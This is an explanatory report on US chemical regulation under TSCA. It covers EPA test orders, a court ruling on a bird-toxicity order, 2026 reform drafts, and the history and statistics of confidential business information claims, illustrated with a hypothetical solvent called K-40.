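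| Explain why it chose an order | Met. An order was faster, and EPA was behind schedule. |
| Show that the information was necessary | Met. EPA did not have to show that birds were exposed to harmful amounts. |
| Consider costs and laboratories | Not met. The cost estimate was not public, and EPA had not considered whether laboratories were available. |

The two rulings in EPA's favour, which one of the three judges did not join, matter more for future orders than EPA's defeat does, because they confirm that EPA can choose orders for their speed. They also confirm that the 1988 standard, which required some basis for inferring exposure, does not apply to the new power.

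EPA could have avoided most of this defeat by publishing work it had already done. It had tried three computer models and had a good reason for rejecting each. One found no chemicals similar enough to compare, one predicted effects only on aquatic species, and one dealt with cancer in humans. EPA had also told the court why toxicologists don't apply results from mammals to birds, but had left this out of the order. Adding such explanations to an order should not take long.

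The court also refused the Vinyl Institute's request to add a consultant's report, because the companies had missed their chance to submit it. The order had given them 30 days to submit existing studies and other relevant information, and they had neither done so nor asked for more time. Henderson rejected the argument that they first needed to see everything EPA had considered.

In a later article, the Vinyl Institute acknowledged that the court had set a relatively low bar for EPA to reissue the order. The institute was less certain what the ruling meant for the orders EPA had issued on other chemicals at the same time. In April 2026, almost three years after the original deadline for the evaluation, EPA's list still had no replacement order or bird study for 1,1,2-trichloroethane.

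### The 2026 proposals

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft bill (2026) would keep test orders but make them harder to issue. For every order under the 2016 power, EPA would have to find that testing is necessary and that it lacks sufficient information of the required scientific quality. It would not have to find a risk, so the bill would not fully restore the old circularity. The quality requirement might sometimes help EPA, since a poor study would no longer count as sufficient. But companies could challenge both findings in court, where EPA already faces a demanding standard.

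The draft would also narrow the older power based on production and exposure. EPA can currently use it if a chemical reaches either people or the environment in large enough amounts, but the draft would require both. A solvent that thousands of workers breathe indoors might not qualify if little of it escapes outside.

Another change would stop EPA from using the older power to order tests on impurities and unintentional by-products that it has exempted from reporting. The GenX in the Cape Fear River shows the danger of exempting by-products, because it came from one that EPA's 2009 order did not cover.

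Test methods would have to be "technically feasible" and relate to a chemical's intended and known uses. The feasibility requirement could protect companies from demands that no laboratory can meet. The limit on uses could make it harder for EPA to study foreseeable but undocumented uses, such as mechanics using K-40 to clean their hands.

The draft's last important change would let EPA consider costs when deciding whether to act on alarming results. If information suggests a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, gene mutations or birth defects, section 4 gives EPA 180 days, which it can extend by 90, to begin action or publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable. At present EPA must make that finding without considering costs. Under the draft, it could decide not to act because of the cost of controlling the chemical, even if its view of the danger had not changed.

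A Senate committee published its own draft in February, which Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes as more modest overall and mainly concerned with speeding up reviews of new chemicals. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners were still urging the Senate not to weaken the Act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

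## Claiming confidentiality under the 1976 rules

When K-40's maker sends test results to EPA, it also decides which parts to mark as confidential. Under the 1976 Act, that decision was usually final. Often the company only had to tick a box, and EPA then had to keep the information secret unless it challenged the claim and won.

Section 14 protected trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, the same material that agencies may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records. Federal officials and their contractors could see it, but state regulators, foreign governments and the public generally could not. EPA could release even this information if necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, but a single section 8(e) notice would rarely be enough to prove such a risk.

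At first EPA made companies justify their confidentiality claims when they filed a notice for a new chemical, but it dropped this requirement in 1982. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarises a 1992 consultants' study of EPA's records. Companies claimed the chemical's name as confidential in about 70 per cent of new-chemical notices between 1979 and 1982, and in 92 per cent by 1990. Companies were also learning over the same period that EPA rarely questioned a claim, so the rule change was probably not the only cause of the increase.

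EPA did ask for reasons in some cases. Duvall and Franz, who set out the industry's position in *TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* (2012), note that by then companies had to justify claims in studies they submitted with new-chemical notices, under testing requirements or under section 8(e). But written reasons make little difference unless someone checks them, and the EPA Office of Inspector General found in *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010) that EPA did not systematically verify claims and deferred to the companies that made them.

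Companies also chose how long a claim would last, and often set no end date. EPA sometimes kept information secret even when nobody had asked it to. In 2009, after finding this mistake in records going back to 1998, it announced that it would release information on 530 chemicals.

### Why EPA rarely challenged a claim

To challenge a claim, EPA had to ask the company to justify it, review the answer, and then ask the company to agree to release the information. If the company refused, staff had to persuade EPA's lawyers to issue a formal denial and send it by certified mail. The company then had 30 days to go to court, where it could block the release until a judge ruled.

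EPA told GAO in 2005 that it lacked the resources to challenge many confidentiality claims. It challenged about 14 a year, mostly in health and safety studies of chemicals already on the market, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. EPA was then receiving about 1,500 new-chemical notices a year, and about 95 per cent contained some confidential material. Even if EPA had directed every challenge at those notices, it would have challenged only about one in a hundred.

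The penalties also discouraged challenges. An EPA employee who wrongly disclosed confidential information could face criminal prosecution, even if, according to Denison, the information had never qualified for protection. An employee who was unsure about a claim therefore had a strong personal reason not to challenge it. A company faced no penalty for a false claim. The worst likely outcome was that EPA would ask it to withdraw the claim, so it had little reason to limit what it claimed as confidential.

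The secrecy also made EPA's own work harder. The agency kept paper copies in a special centre, and only staff who reviewed new-chemical and section 8(e) notices could open the electronic files. Anyone else at EPA needed security training and clearance, whatever other government clearances they held. EPA's Office of Inspector General found that some of the protected information was already public, in manufacturers' advertising or other EPA databases. EPA scientists also had to work out the structure of GenX after DuPont had already dropped its confidentiality claim.

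### How much was secret

The figure of 95 per cent for new-chemical notices includes every notice that contained any confidential material, even if that was only the address of a factory or the quantity the company planned to make. A hidden chemical name matters more to the public, especially in a section 8(e) notice, where the company is reporting a possible danger.

Several sources have counted the confidentiality claims in section 8(e) notices. The news site Common Dreams (2010) published EPA figures on hidden names, and *Off the Books*, an analysis by the environmental campaign group EWG, used data that EWG had requested from the agency.

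| Period | What companies claimed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 to 1985 | Any information | 15 to 18 per cent of notices | Denison |
| 1990 | Any information | 48 per cent of notices | Denison |
| Fiscal years 2006 to 2009 | The chemical's name | More than 40 per cent of chemicals | Common Dreams |
| January to August 2009 | The chemical's name | More than half of studies | EWG |
| Estimate published in 2010 | Any information | As high as 50 per cent of notices | EPA Office of Inspector General |

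The last two figures are not quite consistent, perhaps because they cover different periods, but companies were evidently hiding the chemical's name in about half of these notices by 2009. Some of those claims were legitimate, because many section 8(e) notices concern chemicals still in research, and section 14 generally opened a study to the public only if the chemical was on sale or if the Act required testing or a new-chemical notice.

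Companies also kept chemical names off the public version of the TSCA Inventory. EWG counted about 17,000 secret chemicals among the 83,000 on the list, including nearly two-thirds of those added since 1976. When EPA began reviewing such claims in 2010, it put the number at more than 16,000. Most of these chemicals were probably not widely used, since EPA listed only 575 that at least one site made or imported in quantities above 25,000 pounds a year. But at least ten of the highest-volume secret chemicals went into children's products.

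It is harder to say how many claims were improper, because EPA checked so few. In a 1990 trial, it challenged every confidentiality claim in a large number of health and safety submissions, and the companies withdrew or narrowed every one. The result is strong evidence about claims in safety studies, where section 14 gave companies little protection, but not about claims covering production volumes or customers. Some companies may also have given up valid claims that were not worth arguing over.

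One company in the trial had hidden both its own name and the chemical's in a section 8(e) notice. When asked why, it said that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to do more research before causing public concern that might prove unnecessary. The company was using the confidentiality rules to manage its reputation rather than to protect a trade secret, and it did so for a result that Congress had wanted reported immediately.

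The consultants compared TSCA with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution from factories. In 1988 companies filed more than 70,000 forms for the register and made only 23 trade secret claims. The law behind the register required companies to justify each claim when they made it and have a senior official certify it, and a false claim could lead to civil or criminal penalties. These rules surely reduced the number of claims, but the comparison exaggerates their effect because the register covers a published list of known pollutants, while many TSCA notices describe newly invented chemicals whose names are more likely to be valuable secrets.

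### Studies of unnamed chemicals

Section 14 always gave health and safety studies less protection than other business information. EPA could publish a study of K-40 as long as it did not disclose how the company made the solvent or, if K-40 were a mixture, the proportions of its ingredients. The Act did not directly address whether EPA could also publish the solvent's chemical name.

EPA's regulations treated the chemical's name as part of the study, but the agency often withheld it. Under a 1983 rule on new chemicals, a company could keep the name secret if readers did not need it to interpret the study, and EPA encouraged companies to supply an informative generic name instead. EPA generally removed the name from section 8(e) notices whenever a company claimed it was confidential, even if the chemical was on the public Inventory. As a result, the public could read that a chemical might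 be dangerous without being able to identify it.

EPA changed its practice twice in 2010. In January, EPA's *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities Submitted under Section 8(e)* (2010) announced that the agency expected to reject confidentiality claims for chemical names in section 8(e) notices if the chemical was already on the public Inventory. This was the easy case, because revealing a name from a public list gives away very little.

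The second change came in May, when EPA's *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities Contained in Health and Safety* (2010) extended the policy to studies submitted under any part of TSCA and to chemicals missing from the public list. From August, EPA expected to disclose a chemical's name unless the name contained information about the manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.

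EPA used formaldehyde to explain the difference. Any chemist can work out that oxidising methanol produces formaldehyde, but the name does not describe that process. By contrast, some polymers are named after the ingredients that react to form them, such as "safflower oil, polymer with adipic acid, glycerol and phthalic anhydride". EPA would protect a name like that, or publish a version without the process information.

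Companies had argued that a competent rival could often deduce the process from a chemical's name, so disclosing the name amounted to disclosing the process. EPA replied that the rival would then be learning the process from its own expertise or from public sources, not from the agency. It added that if the companies' argument were correct, they could keep almost every name secret, and the rule opening studies to the public would have very little effect.

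Many companies then gave up their claims voluntarily, according to EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*, and some agreed that the claims had been inappropriate from the start. In June 2011 EPA announced that it had lifted confidentiality for more than 150 chemicals.

### Industry's legal objections

Duvall, a lawyer in private practice, and Franz, a director of the American Chemistry Council, argued that the 2010 policy misread the Act. They pointed out that section 14's provision on disclosing studies did not mention chemical names and only stated that EPA was not prohibited from disclosing the studies. In their view, EPA still had to protect any trade secret inside a study and weigh secrecy against the public's need to understand the results.

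They found support in another part of the Act. When EPA announces that it has received a notice for a new chemical, it must describe the chemical by its generic class unless the public interest requires more detail. They argued that it would be strange for Congress to protect a name in the announcement and then force EPA to reveal it in the accompanying study.

Duvall and Franz also relied on the history of the clause on studies. In the mid-1970s, pesticide companies claimed that whole safety studies were trade secrets. EPA's general counsel rejected this in March 1976, but concluded that secret formulas still deserved protection. The clause first appeared in a TSCA bill two months later, so Duvall and Franz read it as adopting the same compromise. They listed five other laws on chemicals, passed between 1972 and 1986, that required companies or EPA to disclose health information but allowed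 some chemical names to stay secret.

These arguments make the question harder than EPA's notices suggested, but EPA had the better reading for chemicals on the market. Congress wrote two exceptions into the clause, for processes and for the proportions of mixtures, and could easily have added a third for names. A House report on the bill also said that health and safety information was not entitled to confidentiality under either TSCA or the Freedom of Information Act, so it is hard to read disclosure as optional.

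The comparison with pesticides is weaker than it looks because, as Duvall and Franz themselves explain, pesticide makers had to print the active ingredients on the label and could hide only the other ingredients. Someone reading a pesticide study could therefore usually identify the most important chemical. The generic names in EPA's announcements have a narrower explanation as well. An earlier Senate report had defended them because naming a chemical before commercial production would often reveal a trade secret, which is a weaker concern once the chemical is on sale.

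Industry's best legal point was that EPA already let companies keep their names, financial statistics and product codes out of published studies, although the clause did not mention these exceptions either. But a reader can understand what a solvent does to a rat's liver without the manufacturer's product code, while it is much harder to act on that result without knowing which solvent was tested.

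### Whether a generic name is enough

Duvall and Franz proposed that companies supply generic names that describe a chemical's structure, and justify each confidentiality claim when they make it. They argued that a generic name could be more useful than the exact one. They searched Toxline, a database of research on toxic substances, for chemicals whose names EPA had released in 2009. For one chemical, they found no studies under its exact name and registry number, but 279 under "salicylaldehyde", a word from its generic name.

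This is a fair point about new chemicals, which may have no published literature. A toxicologist can learn a good deal from related substances and spot a result that looks odd for that chemical family. But anyone who knows a chemical's exact name can work out its family and search for both, while someone who has only the generic name can't work out the exact one.

Generic names are also much less useful to people outside laboratories. Like the garage owner wondering about K-40, a town's residents can't tell from the name of a chemical family whether the chemical in the study is in their water.

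### What secrecy is worth to a company

Companies had good reasons to protect some names. A new chemical or mixture usually costs millions of dollars to develop, and companies often can't patent the result. Small firms may depend on an original combination of ordinary chemicals. Dow told Congress in 1973 that a company can replace buildings and equipment at a predictable cost, but can never recover a secret that its competitors have learned.

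Competitors can discover some of these secrets by reverse engineering, or analysing a product to find out what is in it. If a competitor could buy a can of K-40 and identify the solvent in an afternoon, publishing the solvent's name would do the manufacturer little harm. But a 1980 government report explained that reverse engineering may not work for catalysts, which speed up a reaction, or intermediates, which manufacturers turn into something else, because they may not be detectable in the finished product. Competitors could learn from a safety study naming such a chemical that it has commercial value or that a company uses it in a particular process.

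Section 14 opened studies of a mixture to the public only after the mixture had been offered for sale, even if every ingredient was already well known. According to Duvall and Franz, EPA nevertheless disclosed the ingredients of a Procter & Gamble mixture that the company had described as still in development.

They also warned that EPA's policy could discourage companies from inventing safer chemicals and drive jobs abroad. Both are possible, but they didn't estimate how often either would happen. Disclosure could also increase demand for safer products, because customers who can see which chemical failed a test have a reason to look for a substitute.

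The studies are valuable even apart from any name they contain. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) describe a problem much older than the 2016 amendments. They explain that companies increasingly need safety data to sell chemicals in other countries. Under European law, several companies may pay for one study together and sign agreements that forbid its publication unless a law requires it. A newcomer that wants to rely on the study would normally have to pay a share of its cost. They argue that if EPA posts the whole report online, the owners can no longer charge for it.

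This gives companies a reason not to voluntarily send studies to EPA, including studies that would help the agency assess a chemical. It is a weaker reason for secrecy in section 8(e) notices, which companies must file anyway. It also concerns the full report, and a company can reveal the chemical's name and the harm it caused without losing the report's commercial value.

Bergeson and colleagues suggest several compromises. EPA could publish a version of the study without the details that a rival would need for registration, or write its own detailed summary, as it does for pesticides. It could also let people read the full report in a reading room without copying it, or after signing a confidentiality agreement with the owner. A summary would be enough for most of the public. Independent scientists who want to check the company's conclusions need the underlying data, so the reading room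 would suit them better, provided they remained free to publish their criticisms.

### What state officials could not see

EPA could also have shared more information without publishing it. GAO describes a study in which Illinois regulators, with the cooperation of EPA and chemical companies, used toxicity data companies had submitted under TSCA. The data helped them identify chemicals for contingency plans, which alert emergency crews to highly toxic substances at a site. The regulators also found possible violations of state rules, including cases where companies had given information to EPA but not to the state.

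If a warehouse full of K-40 caught fire, the fire service would need to know what the vapour does to people before sending anyone in. The Illinois study shows that state officials had practical uses for data that EPA normally could not give them. It does not describe an accident that secrecy made worse, so it can't show how much harm the rules caused.

In 2005 EPA told GAO that states had not been very aggressive in asking for this information. Based on informal discussions with state officials, EPA believed the data might no longer be a high priority for them, but it had not studied the question fully. State officials may not have asked because they did not know what EPA had. The consultants had found in 1992 that EPA often concealed even the fact that a company had made a confidentiality claim, so outsiders could not tell whether the agency held anything relevant to them.

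Industry representatives told GAO that they would accept states having access to confidential information if there were adequate safeguards against leaks. They also had no objection in principle to renewing their claims after five years or more, since many secrets lose their value with time. In the 1990s EPA had considered requiring renewal but had not done so, and Congress did not change the law on either point until 2016.

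## Claiming confidentiality since 2016

Since 22 June 2016, when the Lautenberg Act took effect, a company that claims information as confidential under TSCA has had to certify that each claim is sound and, for most kinds of information, explain why in writing. EPA must review many of these claims by a deadline, and protection usually lapses after ten years unless the company renews it.

The current text of section 14 is in the U.S. Code. In a rule that took effect on 7 August 2023, EPA (2023) set out how companies make confidentiality claims and how the agency reviews them. It covers nearly all submissions under TSCA, including section 8(e) notices.

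### Making a claim

K-40's maker has to claim confidentiality at the same time as it files its notice. If it leaves the claim out, EPA may publish the information without further warning. A company official must certify that:

- the company has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential
- no other federal law requires its disclosure
- there is a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position
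- there is a reasonable basis to believe that nobody can readily discover the information through reverse engineering

The official also certifies that the company's written explanation is true. The full statement, in EPA's *Making CBI Claims in TSCA Submissions*, ends with a reminder that knowing and wilful misrepresentation is a crime. Officials now have a personal reason to reconsider a doubtful claim.

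The written explanation, or substantiation, consists of answers to EPA's questions. The company must describe the harm that disclosure would do and explain why that harm would be substantial and is probable rather than just possible. It must also describe its precautions to protect the information and account for any public document that already contains it, such as a safety data sheet, an advertisement or a patent. EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* warns that simply asserting a loss of competitive advantage is not enough.

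EPA asks more questions when a company claims a chemical's name as confidential. If the company says that nobody knows the chemical is on the American market, it must certify that it searched the internet on a given date and found no evidence that anyone does. It must also say whether the chemical leaves the factory in products, waste water or emissions, and whether a competitor could identify it by analysis. K-40's maker would find these questions awkward, since any competitor can buy a drum of the solvent and have a laboratory analyse it.

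EPA left two questions about reverse engineering out of a rule on names on the TSCA Inventory, and a federal appeals court ruled against the omission in 2019. The ruling in effect made the explanations that companies had already filed deficient, according to the Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates' *TSCA CBI Substantiation Guidance* (2020).

A company that claims a chemical's name as confidential must supply a generic name for the public. The generic name must describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable, and in most cases it may hide only one structural element. "Halogenated solvent" would probably be too vague, because it reveals almost nothing about the molecule. If the chemical is already on the Inventory, the company must normally use the generic name listed there.

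The company also prepares a public copy of its documents with only the confidential parts removed. EPA can treat the copy as deficient if it is blank or much shorter than the original.

If part of a claim is missing, EPA notifies the company and puts the submission on hold for up to ten business days. Some commenters on the rule wanted EPA to reject such submissions or publish the information at once. EPA replied that immediate publication would probably lead to long lawsuits, while a short hold would get the information to the public sooner. For a new chemical, the hold also delays EPA's safety review, which gives the company a good reason to correct the mistake quickly. Companies have less reason to hurry with a section 8(e) notice, because they are not waiting for EPA's permission.

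Industry accepted the need to justify claims. Denison notes in *Getting it up front* that the American Chemistry Council endorsed the idea in 2013 and that more than 60 trade associations acknowledged the new requirement in a letter to EPA. He argues that the requirement leaves EPA more of its 90-day review period to assess a claim, and that in EPA's experience companies claim less information as confidential when they have to give reasons. The 2023 rule added little work. EPA estimated that it would take 1,100 companies a total of 2,945 hours in the first year, or less than three hours each, not counting the work the Act already required.

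### Claims that need no explanation

The Act exempts seven kinds of information from substantiation:

- specific details of how a company makes or processes a chemical
- marketing and sales information
- the identity of suppliers and customers
- the full composition of a mixture and the percentage of each ingredient
- specific information about how a chemical is used in a process, mixture or article
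- exact production or import volumes
- the name of a chemical that is not yet on sale, if the company claimed it as confidential in its new-chemical notice

The company must still claim these items as confidential and certify the claim, but EPA does not routinely review these claims. Protection lasts indefinitely unless the company withdraws the claim or EPA learns that the information does not qualify. EPA can later require the company to justify a claim, for example if someone requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act.

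Most of these exemptions are sensible. A customer list, for example, is valuable to a competitor and reveals little about a chemical's dangers. The exemption for specific uses is harder to defend, since people need to know which products contain a chemical to judge whether they are exposed to it.

### What a company cannot keep secret

As under the 1976 Act, the public can generally see health and safety studies once a chemical is on sale, except for details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. EPA may also publish total production volumes, as ranges if necessary, and the kind of general descriptions of processes and uses that an industry customarily shares.

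If EPA bans or phases out a chemical, it presumes that all confidentiality protection for information about that chemical has ended. The company has 30 days to argue otherwise, and must overcome a presumption that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest in confidentiality. The presumption that protection has ended does not cover information about uses that EPA has exempted from the ban, and usually does not cover information about exports.

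EPA still counts a chemical's name as part of any study of it. One commenter on the 2023 rule proposed that companies use a generic name in studies instead. EPA refused because this would contradict its longstanding policy and because companies usually attach their studies to forms that name the chemical anyway.

However, EPA does not count everything in a study report as part of the study. The Act's definition includes "underlying" information, which EPA takes to mean information on which the study's results depend. EPA therefore excludes technicians' names, the company's own name, its internal product codes, and its financial and marketing information. Some commenters argued that the Act does not allow any such exclusions.

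### The K-40 notice, line by line

Suppose K-40 is on sale and its maker files a notice containing the rat study, the air measurements from a customer's garage and some background on the business. The company wants to withhold as much as possible.

| Line in the notice | Can the company withhold it? |
|---|---|
| The company's name and address | Yes, for ten years at a time, if it can show likely competitive harm |
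| The name of the independent laboratory | No. EPA protects a laboratory's name only if the laboratory is part of the company or closely affiliated with it |
| The chemical name of K-40 | No, unless the name would reveal a confidential manufacturing process |
| The code that the company gave the laboratory for its sample | Yes, for ten years at a time, with an explanation |
| The doses, the liver damage and the data on each rat | No |
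| The concentration of K-40 in the garage's air | No. Studies of occupational exposure count as health and safety studies |
| The name of the garage | Probably. Customers' names need no explanation, but EPA does not list them among the things that fall outside a study |
| The names of laboratory staff and of the mechanics | Yes, to protect their privacy |
| The temperature and catalyst used to make K-40 | Yes, without explanation or an end date |
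| The exact quantity made last year | Yes, without explanation or an end date, though EPA may publish a total or a range |
| "Garages use K-40 to degrease metal parts" | No. This is a general description of use |
| The price of the rat study | Yes, for ten years at a time, with an explanation |

The public copy should therefore contain everything a toxicologist needs to judge the study. The confidentiality claim most worth contesting is the one on the chemical's name, because if the company loses it, a garage owner can compare the name with the label on the drum.

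The company could withhold much more if K-40 were still in research. Studies of a chemical can be confidential if it is not on sale and not subject to a testing requirement or new-chemical notice, so the company could try to protect even the liver results. It would not have to justify keeping the chemical's name confidential, and EPA would not routinely review that claim. The Act's wording limits this exemption to names claimed as confidential in a new-chemical notice, but EPA also applies it to section 8(e) notices on research chemicals.

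Once a chemical goes on sale, the reasons for secrecy weaken and the study is open to the public under the Act, but EPA does not automatically revisit the earlier confidentiality claim. Commenters on the 2023 rule asked EPA to revisit claims when a company reports that it has begun production. EPA declined because the Act requires a review within 90 days of the original claim, and production usually starts much later. The public copy can therefore stay redacted until someone requests the study or EPA finds another reason to review the claim.

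### What EPA must do

EPA must decide within 90 days on every claim to keep confidential the name of a chemical that is on sale. It must also review at least 25 per cent of other non-exempt claims. To do this, it takes every fourth submission that contains such claims, in order of arrival, and reviews all the non-exempt claims in it. Most claims that do not concern a name therefore never get a routine review, although the company has had to write an explanation for each one.

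If EPA rejects a claim, it must give the company its reasons and wait 30 days before disclosing the information. The company can sue in a federal district court during that time, and EPA must then generally wait for the ruling. Afterwards, the company should submit a revised public copy. If it does not do this within 30 days, EPA may publish the missing information.

Even a hopeless claim could thus keep K-40's name from the public for about four months, if EPA used its full 90 days and then gave 30 days' notice. That is slow for a warning the company had to send within 30 days. EPA can move faster if it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, a decision it must make without considering costs. It then has to give the company only 15 days' notice, or none if the harm is imminent and substantial.

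A claim also stays in force if EPA misses its deadline. If claims lapsed instead, EPA would have a reason to work faster, but a backlog could expose genuine trade secrets, and no later decision could make them secret again. The present rule protects companies from EPA's delays, but it makes the public wait longer for information that doesn't qualify as confidential.

When EPA approves a claim to keep a chemical's name confidential, it gives the chemical a unique identifier and must use it on all the public information it holds about that chemical. It publishes a list of these identifiers every year, with each claim's expiry date. Researchers can use the identifier to find other documents on the same unnamed chemical, which was hard when EPA published only generic names. If the claim expires or fails, EPA must link the identifier to the real name as far as practicable.

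### How long a secret lasts

Protection lasts ten years from the date of the claim, unless the information is of an exempt kind. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before protection expires. To extend it, the company must apply at least 30 days before it expires and justify the claim again, though it may reuse its earlier explanation if it certifies that the explanation is still true. EPA can grant any number of ten-year extensions. In January 2026, EPA published a notice about the first claims under the new law, which reached their ten-year limit that June.

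Expiry should remove many claims that no longer matter to anyone, because a company must act to keep them. It does not force a company to give up a secret that is still valuable.

EPA can also reopen a claim early. It may do so if it has made the chemical a high priority for evaluation, if the chemical is in active use, or if disclosure would help the agency evaluate or restrict it. It must do so if a Freedom of Information Act request covers the information, if it has good reason to think the claim is invalid, or if it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk.

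A manufacturer can lose confidentiality for a chemical's name because of another company's report. If a customer reports the chemical to EPA under certain rules and does not claim the name as confidential, EPA may move the name to the public Inventory. Commenters objected that some customers do not know exactly which chemical they are handling and could end its confidentiality by accident. EPA accepted that this might happen and said it would address the problem in individual reporting rules.

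### Who may see confidential information

State, local and tribal governments can now obtain confidential data if they need it to administer or enforce a law. They must apply in writing and have an agreement with EPA to protect the information about as well as the agency does. A company that objects can sue, but the lawsuit does not stop EPA from sharing the data with a state.

A doctor or nurse who suspects that K-40 has made a mechanic ill can also ask for its chemical identity. Except in an emergency, the doctor or nurse must explain in writing why the information would help and sign a confidentiality agreement, and EPA must give the company 15 days' notice. Health and environmental professionals who work for federal, state or tribal agencies can ask in the same way.

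The rules are looser in an emergency. If a warehouse full of K-40 catches fire, firefighters, paramedics and poison control staff can get the information on request and sign any agreement later. EPA then tells the company as soon as practicable.

Anyone who receives confidential information in these ways and wilfully passes it to someone not entitled to it faces a fine or up to a year in prison. The 1976 penalty covered only federal employees and contractors. Medical professionals may still give a patient the information needed for diagnosis or treatment.

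These provisions fill a serious gap in the old law, but they mainly help people who already know what to ask for. A doctor has to suspect a particular exposure before requesting the chemical's identity. University toxicologists, trade unions, journalists and the garage owner have no special access, so they still depend on the public copy.

### Whether the reform narrowed secrecy

The reform made confidentiality harder to claim, limited how long most claims last, and gave more people access to confidential data. It changed much less about what a company may keep secret. Section 14(b) lists the information that the Act does not protect, and its wording on studies has changed little since Congress passed the Act in 1976.

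| Subject | Section 14(b) in 1976 | Section 14(b) now |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of chemicals on sale, or subject to testing or new-chemical notices | EPA may disclose them | Unchanged |
| Exception for manufacturing processes | Covers "any data which discloses processes" | Covers "any information, including formulas (including molecular structures)", that discloses processes |
| Exception for mixtures | Covers the proportion of each ingredient | Unchanged |
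| Confidential information mixed with public information | Not mentioned | Keeps its protection |
| Total volumes and general descriptions of processes and uses | Not mentioned | EPA may disclose them |
| Chemicals that EPA bans or phases out | Not mentioned | EPA presumes that protection has ended |

While the bill was before Congress, the Environmental Defense Fund's *TSCA reform legislation* described it as still excluding studies and their underlying data from confidentiality protection.

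The main dispute was over chemical names. In March 2016 the Environmental Defense Fund (2016) criticised SOCMA for seeking a law that would let companies keep the names of chemicals in studies secret. The Fund gave the hypothetical example of a university researcher searching for "unobtanium trichloride", who would find nothing because EPA had published the company's studies without that name. Congress did not give companies such a general right, but it added the words about formulas and molecular structures.

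The better reading of the new words is close to the one that Earthjustice (2012) gave of the old text, under which a name in a study is secret only if it is genuinely confidential and would reveal a process or the proportions of a mixture. The new words mention formulas and structures only as examples of information, and the exception still covers only information that "discloses processes". A company could argue that Congress mentioned formulas and structures because it regarded them as information about processes. Almost every name would then qualify for secrecy, since a full chemical name describes the molecule's structure. But if Congress had wanted to protect every structure, it would not have needed to mention processes.

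EPA's 2023 rule repeats the new words and keeps that basic test, but the words may still matter in individual cases. In 2010 EPA rejected the companies' argument that disclosing a name amounts to disclosing the process, but a company can now cite the Act's wording, which treats a molecular structure as something that may disclose a process. EPA wrote in 2023 that many claims for names in studies would still be valid after review, because of the exceptions for processes and mixtures. The new words either left the scope of secrecy unchanged or widened it.

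The clause on mixed information also helps companies. EPA has long let them keep their own names out of published studies, although the 1976 Act contained no such exception. EPA now cites the new clause as part of its justification for this practice.

The other additions to section 14(b) narrow secrecy only slightly. A general description of a use was hardly a valuable secret if the industry customarily shares it. The presumption about banned chemicals is broader, because it can cover customer lists and recipes, but it applies only after EPA has finished the long process of restricting a chemical, and people usually need the information much earlier.

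Congress also limited EPA's power to question claims. The agency can no longer demand explanations more extensive than section 14 requires, so it could not write a rule that made companies routinely justify hiding their customers or production volumes. It cannot make a company justify a claim from before 22 June 2016 unless it has one of the Act's specific reasons to reopen the claim, so many older claims can stand until someone requests the information.

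Even with these limits, the new procedure probably reduces secrecy overall, because much of the old secrecy came from claims that nobody checked, some of them for information the law had never protected.

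## Reviewing confidentiality claims: the record since 2016

In 2005 EPA was challenging about 14 confidentiality claims a year. Under the new law, it had rejected at least one claim in 4,210 cases by April 2025, or nearly 500 a year.

EPA keeps a running count of these reviews on its web page *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. A case is usually one company's filing with any later amendments. By 1 April 2025, EPA had made final decisions in 10,693 cases. It approved all the claims it reviewed in 6,483 cases (61 per cent), denied them all in 3,042 (28 per cent) and split its decision in 1,168 (11 per cent). EPA does not appear to have published a newer count.

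These percentages do not show how much of what companies keep confidential deserves protection. EPA reviews only a sample of the claims that don't concern chemical names, and it set aside 4,006 cases in which every claim was exempt from review. The totals also combine all types of filing, so they do not show how claims in section 8(e) notices or safety studies fared.

### Why denials rose

By June 2019, EPA had fully denied the confidentiality claims in only five of the 572 cases it had decided, according to a count reproduced in National Law Review. A year later, EPA reported 602 full denials among 1,581 decisions.

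| Cases received from 22 June 2016 to | June 2019 | June 2020 | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 523 | 882 | 6,333 | 6,483 |
| Denied in full | 5 | 602 | 2,846 | 3,042 |
| Split | 34 | 97 | 1,050 | 1,168 |
| Denial still open to appeal | 10 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| All final decisions | 572 | 1,581 | 10,229 | 10,693 |
| Company withdrew its claims | 415 | 430 | 570 | 573 |

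The last two columns are not strictly comparable with the first two because in August 2021 EPA began counting most filings that cover several chemicals as several cases.

EPA does not explain the jump between 2019 and 2020. Perhaps it at first let companies withdraw weak claims, and later issued formal denials instead. The last row of the table shows that companies withdrew all their claims in 415 cases in the first three years, but in only 15 more in the fourth. Full denials rose by almost 600 in that fourth year.

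If withdrawals count as failures, the change looks much smaller. Companies lost or withdrew all their claims in 44 per cent of cases by June 2019, 51 per cent by June 2020 and 32 per cent by April 2025. Some companies may have withdrawn sound claims they no longer cared about, so these figures probably overstate how many claims were unsound. Still, EPA's reviews do not seem to have gone from lenient to strict in a single year.

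### Missing explanations

EPA can deny a claim because the company never justified it, or because the agency judges that the information does not qualify as confidential. Only the second kind of denial is good evidence that companies claim too much, since a company that never justified its claim may still have had a real secret.

EPA's totals do not separate the two, but the agency publishes a spreadsheet that gives the type of filing and a short rationale for each decision. A researcher could use it to count each kind and to check how EPA ruled on claims in section 8(e) notices. Such a count would be more useful than the totals for judging the 2016 reform.

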